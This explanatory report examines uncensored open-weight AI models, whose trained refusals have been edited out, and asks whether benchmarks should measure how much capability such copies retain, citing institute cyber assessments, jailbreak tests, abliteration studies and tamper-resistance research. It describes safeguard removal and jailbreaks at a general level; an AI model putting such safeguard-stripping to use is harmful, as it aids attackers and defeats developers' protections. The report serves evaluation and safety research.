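# Should uncensored open-weight AI models be benchmarked for the capability they keep?

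## What is an uncensored open-weight model, and what would a benchmark of one measure?

An uncensored open-weight model is a copy of a freely downloadable AI model that someone has altered to stop it from refusing harmful requests and then republished. Thousands of these copies are in circulation. Some publishers advertise how rarely their copy refuses, but the refusal rate doesn't measure how much of the original model's skill the copy kept. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, could measure that remaining skill.

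### Weights, refusals and why nobody can recall a release

A language model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has about 117 billion of them, which fit in a file of roughly 65 gigabytes. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it only through an interface the developer controls. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that "open-weight" implies less openness than "open source", because most developers of open-weight models keep the training data and training pipeline private.

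Before publishing a model, most large developers train it to decline certain requests, such as a request for working malware. The original release is the version the developer publishes, with this safety training intact. The developer of a closed model can also screen requests with a separate classifier, watch for patterns of abuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Open release gives up those options permanently, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The main protection left is the training stored in the weights, which anyone who has the weights can change. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that refusal can be edited out of a model while most of its other behaviour stays. In this report, safeguard removal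 means any change that makes an open-weight model stop refusing, and an uncensored release is a published copy of a model changed in this way.

A developer who learns of the problem can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old weights stay on other people's disks and on other websites. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. When OpenAI released its own open-weight models, it conceded that determined attackers could train them past their refusals and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Developers have since tried to build models whose safeguards resist tampering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates how well these safeguards work against real attacks as uncertain.

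### How many copies exist, and who uses them

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a widely used site for publishing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored. The figure comes from *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the AI news publication Transformer. Each model's publisher chooses its tags, so the count omits unlabelled copies and includes any models wrongly tagged as uncensored.

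Other counts use different rules and reach different totals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original uncensored models that appeared on the site between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies that other people had repackaged to run on ordinary computers. (A language model sorted them, and nobody checked its labels against human ones.) Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 by tracing family relations between models and training datasets. Their definition is wider because it includes models that never had safety training. The most downloaded model they mention, with more than 19 million downloads, is a developer's own release that had no moderation mechanisms, and it would not count as an uncensored release in the sense used here. The totals therefore do not form a trend, though each is in the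 thousands.

Deleting the first upload of a model leaves it available, because each original had on average 2.4 repackaged copies, spread over separate accounts and sites. Hugging Face has a policy against models designed for attacks, and in October 2026 it took down at least one openly marketed for that purpose, but many others remain.

Nobody knows much about who runs these models, because a downloaded model sends no usage data back to its developer. The closest evidence available concerns software built on top of them. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that integrate or recommend an uncensored model. General-purpose chatbots made up 37 per cent, and cybersecurity and document-processing tools 16 per cent each; the rest included coding aids and programs for erotic role-play and stories. The company classed 25 per cent of the applications as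 explicitly malicious, built for purposes such as hacking, fraud or malware, and 75 per cent as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues documented worse cases, including role-play services involving child sexual abuse material and underground forums where experienced users coach newcomers.

Legitimate users would fall in the ambiguous three quarters. A security tester hired by a company to break into its network may need the same code as a criminal, and a model trained to refuse receives only the request. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He also accepts that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, according to a Taiwanese summary of the same reporting, 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Researchers use altered copies to study how refusal works and what a model can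 do without it. Fiction writers run into refusals over violence, crime and sex, though the evidence for this group is thin and consists mostly of the role-play and storytelling applications. Lin and colleagues classify sexually explicit storytelling as cybercriminal activity. Many novelists would disagree, and any "harmful share" depends on how such categories are drawn.

A developer of software for removing refusals says, in an article by 何, that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the article cites no figures to support this. In the same article, Catherine Flick, a professor who works on ethics and games technology, says the benefits do not make up for the risks. The GitHub figures cannot settle the disagreement because they count applications, not users, and a single malicious program may have one user or ten thousand.

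### Answering, answering correctly and helping

Criminals and security testers both need correct answers, and a refusal count does not measure correctness. Discussions of uncensored models tend to conflate whether the model answers, whether the answer is correct, and whether the answer helps somebody do harm.

A model can comply fully with a request and still get the answer wrong. Suppose a beginner asks how much water to use for bread with 500 grams of flour at 70 per cent hydration, meaning the water weighs 70 per cent as much as the flour. No model would refuse this request. The model replies at once, in a friendly tone, that the right amount is 700 grams, and adds advice about the temperature of the water. The correct amount is 350 grams, and using 700 would make batter instead of dough.

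The first of the three is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The rate is high for uncensored releases but below 100 per cent; 10a Labs cite a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests. The rate is harder to measure than it looks, because a program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot" can misclassify answers. Arditi and colleagues print two answers that such a program would get wrong. One contains no refusal phrase and nothing harmful, and the other opens by declining but then supplies harmful content.

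The second, capability, is whether the answer is right. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) criticised earlier tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) for counting any answer except an explicit refusal as a success, whatever its quality. *WildGuard* (2024), which describes a tool for moderating model output, uses the term "incorrect compliance" for answers like the bread one, where the model does the job badly but shows no sign of trying to refuse.

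Better scoring rules narrow the gap but don't close it. The StrongREJECT rubric, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints, is a set of instructions for a judge, a model that grades another model's answers. The judge marks whether the model refused, then rates how convincing and how specific the answer was, each from 1 to 5. When in doubt, it must give the higher mark. The judge also has to comment on errors, but it gives no separate mark for whether the answer is true. A wrong answer such as "700 grams" could therefore score very well if it sounded confident and included a note on water temperature.

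Stokel-Walker reports measures of both capability and compliance for one recent open-weight model, from tests by the AI company Anthropic. The model wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts. In a separate set of tests, with its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request. That compliance rate doesn't show whether any of the answers would have worked, so it isn't necessarily more alarming than the exploit figure.

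Uplift, the third, is how much more a person can do with the model than the same person could do without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that leading organisations use the term in contradictory ways. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the British institute means what bad actors could carry out, and OpenAI has applied the word to changes between versions of a model. In the sense used here, uplift depends on the user as much as on the model. The correct figure of 350 grams does not help an experienced baker, and a beginner who has it may still ruin the loaf in the oven.

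A laboratory trial shows that a model's capability can differ greatly from the uplift it gives users. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time, which scored strongly on biology benchmarks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the classifiers cannot explain this result.

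Too few participants finished for the trial to detect a modest effect. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. Some of the shortfall was due to limited capability, because in one task the models often supplied wrong details. The models also date from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger.

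Results differ for computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly compared with novices who had only the internet. On one test of knowledge about pathogens, the two groups scored 0.413 and 0.104 respectively. A capable model can do most of a task for the user when it consists of answering questions or writing code, but not when it requires physical work. A benchmark of uncensored releases would involve no human participants, so it could measure compliance and capability but not uplift. Its results would still be relevant to uplift, since a model that gets most answers wrong is unlikely to help anybody much.

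### Retained capability

Retained capability is how well an uncensored release does on a set of tasks compared with the original release under the same conditions. If the original release solves 80 problems out of 100 and the uncensored release solves 72, it has retained 90 per cent of the original's score. In the bread example, if the original release also said 700 grams, the alteration did not cause the error.

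The hardest part of the definition to meet is "under the same conditions". OpenAI reports that its larger open-weight model, with the same weights, scored 50.4 per cent on a 2025 mathematics competition at low reasoning effort and 92.5 per cent at high. Testing an original release at one setting and its uncensored copy at the other could therefore show a large loss that isn't real, or hide one that is. Compression stores the weights less precisely, which can also change a model's answers by itself. Since most of the copies that 10a Labs counted are compressed, a fair test would compare a compressed copy with an original release compressed in the same way.

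Most published comparisons of open-weight models are rankings, which don't measure what a benchmark of an uncensored model would. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated the Chinese model as similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. AISI also compared the model with other developers' models, placing it 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber skills.

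Uncensored models can rank differently by retained capability than by absolute score. Suppose removing safeguards lowers a strong model's score from 80 to 60 and leaves a small model's at 40. The small model has retained all of its capability and the strong model only three quarters, but the strong model is still much more capable. Retained capability measures how the alteration affected a model, but judging how dangerous the altered copy is also requires its absolute score.

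Retained capability has to be measured on tasks that both the original release and the uncensored copy will attempt, such as ordinary mathematics, programming or general science. If the original refuses a harmful question, it scores zero even if it could have answered, and the uncensored copy would seem to have gained skill. AISI had a mild form of this problem when an original release occasionally refused some of AISI's cyber tasks and the testers had to work around the refusals.

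*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) proposes testing a model on harmful tasks with and without its safeguards. Each test estimates effective dangerous capability, which is how much correct help the model gives with those tasks. This depends on both how often the model complies and how skilled it is. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between the two versions. The gap can be wide even if the version without safeguards has lost a tenth of its general skill, because the original release would have refused most of the harmful questions.

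## Who tests open-weight models now, and do they test the uncensored copies?

Government institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan tested leading open-weight models in 2026, mainly to measure how well they could hack. As far as their published findings show, all three tested original releases. A volunteer scores uncensored releases on a public leaderboard, but the scores don't show how much skill a model lost when somebody removed its refusals.

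### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

The American assessment is the most explicit about what it left out. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It compared the model with three closed American models (Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5) and with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are most of the scores, in per cent:

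| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking browser flaws) | 21.4 | not given | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
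| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 roughly matched the closed models in mathematics and came close in science, but was well behind them in hacking and on PortBench. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which appears in nearly every assessment below. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, along with the patch for each. For each flaw, the model must build the most powerful exploit it can, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. There are 16 possible results per flaw, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes, and the model's score is the share it achieves.

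CAISI also put 35 models on a single scale of overall capability, using 15 benchmarks and a method from school testing called item response theory. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes the model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). On CAISI's charts, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies a model's odds of solving any given task by ten.

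CAISI placed no uncensored copy on the scale, but the same scale could measure how much capability a model loses when its safeguards are removed. Suppose an original release solves a certain task 80 per cent of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. An uncensored copy that scored 400 points lower would have odds of 0.4 to 1 and would solve the task about 29 per cent of the time.

Some of CAISI's precautions would apply directly to a test of uncensored releases. It ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users. It first reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks, to check that neither the compression nor a faulty set-up was lowering the scores. It also found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower in mathematics without an answer format that Z.ai recommends, so a fair comparison would use that format for both the original and the uncensored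 copy.

### Which safeguards were on

CAISI distinguishes system-level safeguards, such as classifiers that screen requests, from model-level safeguards, which are the model's trained refusals. In its capability tests, it switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards, which are on for the public, so that blocked requests would not hide what the models could do. GLM-5.2 had no such safeguards to switch off because a download includes only the weights. CAISI says it tested no version of any model with the trained refusals removed.

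These conditions allow a reasonable comparison between open and closed models, but they don't match how someone would run an uncensored release. CAISI gives no reason for leaving such releases out. It already had the servers and the tasks, so the extra work would have been choosing a copy and repeating the runs.

CAISI also tested the models' safeguards, this time with the closed models' system-level protections on. It gave each model 30 cyber requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, and still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

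By contrast, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without any malicious framing. It could have stopped at any point in a task, and each task could run to 300 turns.

CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound because they measure misuse "through prompting alone". Someone who has the weights can also alter the model or download a copy that somebody else has altered, then use whichever version works best, so they can do at least as well as they could by prompting the original. How much better they can do depends on how much capability the altered copy kept, which CAISI did not measure.

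The jailbreak results can't fill that gap, because the quality of a jailbroken model's answers is a poor guide to the quality of an uncensored model's answers. In both cyber and biology, jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. CAISI doesn't explain why, but a jailbreak surrounds the request with other text that may distract the model, whereas users can ask an uncensored release directly.

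CAISI measures detail by counting the relevant keywords in an answer. For the biology questions, CAISI says it assessed compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer, like the one about bread, could score well.

### The British and joint assessments

AISI, the British institute, used two kinds of test to study how long defenders have before hacking skills now confined to closed models appear in models anyone can download. It estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

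The shorter end comes from 70 narrow, single-skill tasks, at levels from technical non-expert to expert. With five attempts per task, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one released five months before it. The longer end comes from simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish. On one of these, "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer networks than narrow tasks.

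AISI does not mention any uncensored versions. It says its setup probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. The occasional refusals came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, mostly on reverse-engineering tasks (working out how a program functions without its source code).

Later in July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it stronger than GLM-5.2 but well short of the best closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, but never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code. The most cyber-capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and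 step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

The joint assessment doesn't mention an uncensored version of Kimi K3 either. There was probably none to download when the assessment was first published on 23 July, because Moonshot AI had made the model available on 16 July but did not plan to publish the weights until 27 July. In the tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

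In all these assessments, the original releases attempted most or all of the hacking work the testers gave them. That may be why the institutes felt little need to test uncensored copies. If a model already builds exploits on request, removing its refusals doesn't help an attacker with that task and may make the model less skilled, so the original release's score is the relevant one. This reasoning doesn't apply to requests the original release refuses, such as the openly malicious ones in CAISI's set of 30. An uncensored copy could help with those, and none of these assessments measured how good that help would be.

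### GLM-5.3 and the trouble with a single score

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, attracted more testers. CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September 2026, found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic. CAISI scored it about 9.8 out of 16 on ExploitBench, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The article presents the figure as a score for GLM-5.3 itself and mentions no altered copy, but a news summary of one score can't establish that CAISI tested nothing else.

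Most of that article concerns a report from Japan's AI Safety Institute, dated 30 October. At the start of October, the institute had concluded from tests of GLM-5.2 that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then ran GLM-5.3 on the same 41 ExploitBench tasks, and the newer model seemed far worse, averaging 0.61 points out of 16 against 2.80 for GLM-5.2.

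The first run went wrong because, according to the logs, GLM-5.3 never called the tool that scores an exploit in 32 of the 41 tasks, so anything it built in those tasks scored no points. The institute changed three settings for how the test software handles the model's reasoning from one step to the next, then ran both models again. GLM-5.3 now averaged 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37. Opus 4.8, included for comparison, averaged 5.22. GLM-5.3 reached the highest grade of exploit on eight flaws, and GLM-5.2 on none. Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it can't tell how much each one contributed.

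日本時事新聞 mentions no uncensored version in its detailed account of the Japanese tests, but the results show how a difference in settings could mislead anyone who plans to test one. The score rose almost fourteenfold between two runs with different settings, even though the weights were unchanged. If a tester had run the original release with the second settings and an uncensored copy with the first, the copy would have appeared to lose more than nine tenths of its skill.

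Smaller differences appear even when nothing has obviously failed. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench result was 21.4 per cent in CAISI's own report and 24 per cent in the joint assessment. The Japanese institute's two runs work out at 17.5 and 21.0 per cent. For GLM-5.3, the institute's 8.34 came from one attempt per task, whereas CAISI's 9.8 used the best of three attempts. An uncensored release that scored a few points below another tester's published figure for the original might therefore have lost no capability.

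The Japanese institute also lists reasons to be careful with the high score. It tested V8 on its own, without the other protections of a real browser, and GLM-5.3 may have seen material about these known flaws in training. Low scores also call for caution, because people who run an open-weight model can give it whatever tools and information they like, and it may then succeed at a task it failed in the test.

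Cost is probably not what stops institutes from repeating such a test on an altered copy. The institute put the fees for running GLM-5.3 through all 41 tasks at about $679 and logged just over 74 hours of running time. If no company hosts the uncensored copy, testers would have to rent hardware, which could cost more, but a government institute could afford that too.

Others have also tested GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to put it level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI used different tests, so this figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular has run the model through simulated attacks.

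### What developers disclose

The developer of an open-weight model is in the best position to test an altered version, because it can do so while it can still decide not to publish the weights. Before OpenAI released its larger open-weight model, it trained a copy of it for misuse, tested that copy, and published the results.

Z.ai disclosed much less about GLM-5.2. It reported strong programming results and placed the model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark that CAISI had built. Z.ai reported no results in the areas closest to misuse, which are hacking skill, safeguards and resistance to agent hijacking (where an attacker hides instructions in the material a model is working on). Outsiders therefore have no baseline from Z.ai for judging what changes when the safeguards are removed.

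Z.ai was more forthcoming about GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai spent the two weeks on a safety evaluation with vetted security partners and published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, ExploitBench and CyberGym.

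Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, also describes how the company ran ExploitBench, including the software around the model, the reasoning effort, the limit of 300 rounds per task and the restrictions on internet access meant to prevent cheating. Outsiders could use these details to rerun the test on an uncensored copy under nearly the same conditions. The details are therefore more useful for measuring retained capability than a score alone.

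However, strengthening a model's controls is different from testing what it can do without them. The two weeks could have made GLM-5.3 harder to misuse through prompts, but Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, judged that the released safeguards were not meaningful.

Anthropic tested a recent open-weight model with the safety restrictions removed, as Stokel-Walker reported. In this respect it has gone further than the government institutes. So an outside organisation can do this work, at least if it has Anthropic's resources.

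### The volunteer leaderboard

The Uncensored General Intelligence (UGI) leaderboard on Hugging Face lists scores for the copies that the institutes leave out. A volunteer who uses the name DontPlanToEnd runs it. People who want an uncensored model can use it to compare altered copies with each other and with the original releases.

The headline score measures how much sensitive or controversial information a model can and will provide. Its questions cover subjects that models commonly refuse to discuss, and, unlike a compliance rate, the score depends on whether the answers are correct. The leaderboard also has a separate willingness score out of ten and a general-knowledge quiz on everyday subjects, such as popular culture, that standard benchmarks tend to neglect.

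The volunteer keeps the questions secret. If they were public, the publisher of an uncensored model could train it on the answers and raise its ranking without making it any better. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good, whether the marking is right, or whether a difference of a few points means anything.

The headline score can't isolate how removing refusals affects a model's knowledge, because the score also depends on how often the model answers. Suppose an original release answers 40 of 100 questions, gets 36 right and refuses the rest, while its uncensored copy answers 95 and gets 67 right. The copy scores higher, but only 71 per cent of its answers are right, compared with 90 per cent of the original's.

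Even that fall doesn't prove that the copy lost knowledge, because the 55 additional questions may be harder. To find out, a tester would have to compare the two models on the 40 questions that both answered, which nobody can do from the total scores.

Some publishers of uncensored copies remove a model's refusals and also train it further, for role-play or fiction for instance, or blend it with other models. If such a copy scores below the original release, the removal or the other changes may be the cause. A test of how removal affects capability would need copies with no other changes, or at least a record of what each publisher did.

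The general-knowledge quiz comes closer to measuring retained capability. An original release is unlikely to refuse a question about a film, so both versions should attempt the same questions. But the quiz tests recall in short answers, while an ExploitBench task can take 300 steps, so a copy could do well on the quiz and still fail partway through a long task.

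## How much skill do models lose when their refusals are removed?

In published tests, most models with their refusals removed scored within a few percentage points of the originals. A few lost much more on a single skill, usually mathematics or programming. Nearly all of these tests used small or mid-sized models and short tasks, so it is unclear how much a leading model would lose on the long hacking tasks that government institutes use.

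### Scores on standard tests

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports the broadest set of measurements. ("Abliteration" is a common name for editing refusals out of a model's weights.) Young made 42 altered copies of ten open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Young ran each copy and its original through the same five tests: 1,000 questions on academic subjects, 500 school mathematics problems, 541 prompts that check whether a model follows exact instructions, and two sets of short programming problems (164 and 500). Each copy's average change across the five tests was between a loss of 4.2 percentage points and a gain of 0.9.

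The gain is weak evidence that any model improved. One problem on the smaller programming test counts for 0.61 points, and Young treats differences of one or two points on any of the tests as noise.

Some of the 42 copies still refused most harmful requests, so their scores are weak evidence of how much capability a model loses when its refusals are removed entirely. However, Young also tested eight copies that other people had published. For two of the newer models, the published copies refused much less often than Young's own and still lost little capability.

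*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) mainly studies whether models notice when someone else has written the start of their answer, but it also tests six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters for lost skill. Each answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, covering only general knowledge, before and after the researchers removed its refusals. Four of the six scored slightly higher afterwards. The largest change was in Qwen3-32B, which fell from 74.7 to 72.6 per cent.

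As a control, the researchers made a random edit of the same kind to each model, and no score moved by more than 0.6 points. Qwen3-32B scored 74.8 after its random edit. The 2.1 points it lost when its refusals were removed therefore probably didn't come from simply disturbing the weights, though with 1,000 questions some of the loss could still be chance.

An earlier and smaller comparison found a much larger loss. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested nine altered copies, three from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The tests covered general knowledge, school mathematics and everyday reasoning, which meant choosing the most plausible continuation of an ordinary scene. The table gives the range of changes across each model's three copies, in percentage points:

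| Original release | General knowledge | School mathematics | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | −0.49 to −0.01 | −4.47 to −0.23 | −0.22 to +0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.76 to −0.28 | −0.91 to −0.15 | −0.16 to +0.08 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −1.56 to −0.03 | −18.81 to +1.51 | −1.54 to −0.16 |

Scores in school mathematics varied most, by a wide margin. The standard error of a score, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, was about 1.3 points in mathematics and 0.4 in the other two subjects. Most of the changes in the table are too small to distinguish from chance, but the loss of 18.81 points is not. That copy of Yi-1.5-9B fell from 70.89 to 52.08 per cent, keeping 73 per cent of the original's score.

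Another uncensored copy of the same model scored 72.40 per cent in mathematics, slightly above the original. The loss therefore depends on more than the original release. Two uncensored copies with the same model name can differ by 20 points, so a test of one is poor evidence about another.

### What an average can hide

The nine copies lost an average of 2.7 points in school mathematics, but most lost almost nothing. The worst copy lost more than a quarter of its score, and without it the average loss was 0.7 points. People download one copy, so the average may be a bad guide to what they get.

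Averaging over several skills can also hide a large loss in one of them. In Young's 2026 tests, one copy of OLMo-2-32B lost 13.2 points on the larger programming test, and one copy of Gemma-4-31B lost 8.4. Neither copy's average across the five tests fell by more than 4.2 points, because a 13.2-point fall on one test lowers a five-test average by only 2.6.

Young also made a few control copies that aren't among the 42. One of these, from Gemma-4-31B, was badly damaged. It lost 53.0 points on the smaller programming test, 33.6 on the larger one, 10.4 on following instructions and 9.7 on academic subjects. It lost an average of 21.4 points over all five tests, which implies that its school mathematics score hardly changed. Testing only school mathematics, the most sensitive test in the 2025 comparison, would have missed this damage.

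A general-knowledge test can catch some of this damage. For *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered many open-weight models and compared their scores on several skills. When a model's general-knowledge score fell by at least 10 per cent, its scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and programming each also fell by at least 10 per cent in 79 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the skill.

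A large fall in general knowledge is a useful warning of broad damage, but a model can still score well on general knowledge after losing other skills. One copy of Yi-1.5-9B with its refusals removed lost 18.81 points in mathematics but only 1.56 in general knowledge.

*TamperBench* doesn't show how much skill models typically lose, because Hossain and colleagues chose their main results partly by how much skill the altered models kept. For each model and type of alteration, they tried 40 variants and reported the one that gave the most harmful answers among those whose general-knowledge score had fallen by no more than 10 per cent. For each of the 21 models in the main comparison, which had up to 8 billion parameters, this search found at least one variant that met the limit and readily answered harmful requests.

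Without the limit, some of the variants that seemed most harmful were heavily degraded. A publisher who compares variants only by how rarely they refuse could therefore release a badly damaged one without noticing.

### Why one skill may suffer more than another

The format of the tests may be part of the explanation. In the study of six models, each model could write at most four tokens (words or pieces of words), and a program took the first A, B, C or D as its answer. An altered model could become somewhat less sure of the right letter but still choose it, leaving its score unchanged.

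A mathematics problem gives a model more chances to fail. Suppose a solution takes eight steps and neither the original release nor the altered copy corrects its mistakes. If the original gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, it solves 85 per cent of such problems. If the altered copy gets each step right 96 per cent of the time, it solves 72 per cent, so a two-point drop in accuracy per step lowers the share of problems solved by 13 points.

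Young expects mathematics to be sensitive for a similar reason: a small disturbance early in a calculation can carry through to the final answer. The same reasoning would apply to programming, since one wrong line can make a whole program fail.

Young also suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may rely on some of the same parts of the network, so that removing refusals damages mathematics. Nobody has tested this on these models, and the scores fit it only partly. Two of the three copies of Yi-1.5-9B kept their mathematical skill, and the damaged copy of Gemma-4-31B lost much of its programming skill but almost none of its mathematics. The damage seems to depend on the combination of model and alteration, so a tester can't know in advance which skill to check.

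### Changes in judgement, confidence and style

All of these tests have right answers, so an altered model could score just as well on them and still behave differently when the evidence doesn't settle a question. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for such changes by having models bet on whether a share price would rise or fall over a week, a task in which skill hardly helps.

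Fafuła, an independent researcher who runs a simulated investment fund, tested Google's Gemma-4-26B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B alongside an altered copy of each, both made by one publisher. Each version played the fund's research director. For each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, in each of 18 weeks, it read four analysts' briefs and the transcript of a debate, then bet on whether the stock would rise or fall. It also rated its confidence from 0 to 1 and wrote a short "confession" of its doubts about the decision. Each version made every decision five times from identical material, for a total of 5,400 decisions per version and 21,600 overall.

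The original releases never refused in this task's 10,800 decisions, so any consistent difference between an original and its copy had to be a side effect of removing refusals.

Both altered copies were more optimistic than their originals, with Gemma betting on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often (95 per cent confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). The Polish market rose by 15.4 per cent over the period, but this can't explain the gap, because both versions of each model were tested on the same market. The altered copies were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. The increase in optimism is the study's firmest result, because Fafuła registered the prediction before collecting the data.

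After their refusals were removed, Gemma's average confidence fell by 0.008 and Qwen's rose by 0.109. Although Gemma's average barely changed, the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16 to 30 per cent. Removing refusals therefore does not always make a model more confident, and nobody could predict the direction of the change for a third model without testing it.

Fafuła had also predicted that the originals would more often report very low confidence (0.45 or less). Such answers were too rare in every version for the data to confirm this.

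The copies also wrote longer confessions, by an average of 4.0 words for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Words expressing doubt fell from 3.68 to 2.73 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen, while concessions such as "although" became more common. This result is more tentative because Fafuła finalized the list of doubt words only after the run.

Altering the models changed their tone but not their consistency. When a version made the same decision five times, its bets agreed in 91 to 95 per cent of cases, whether it was original or altered. The altered Gemma's stated confidence was lower than the original's, but its bets varied no more. Its stated confidence was therefore a misleading guide to how firmly it would act.

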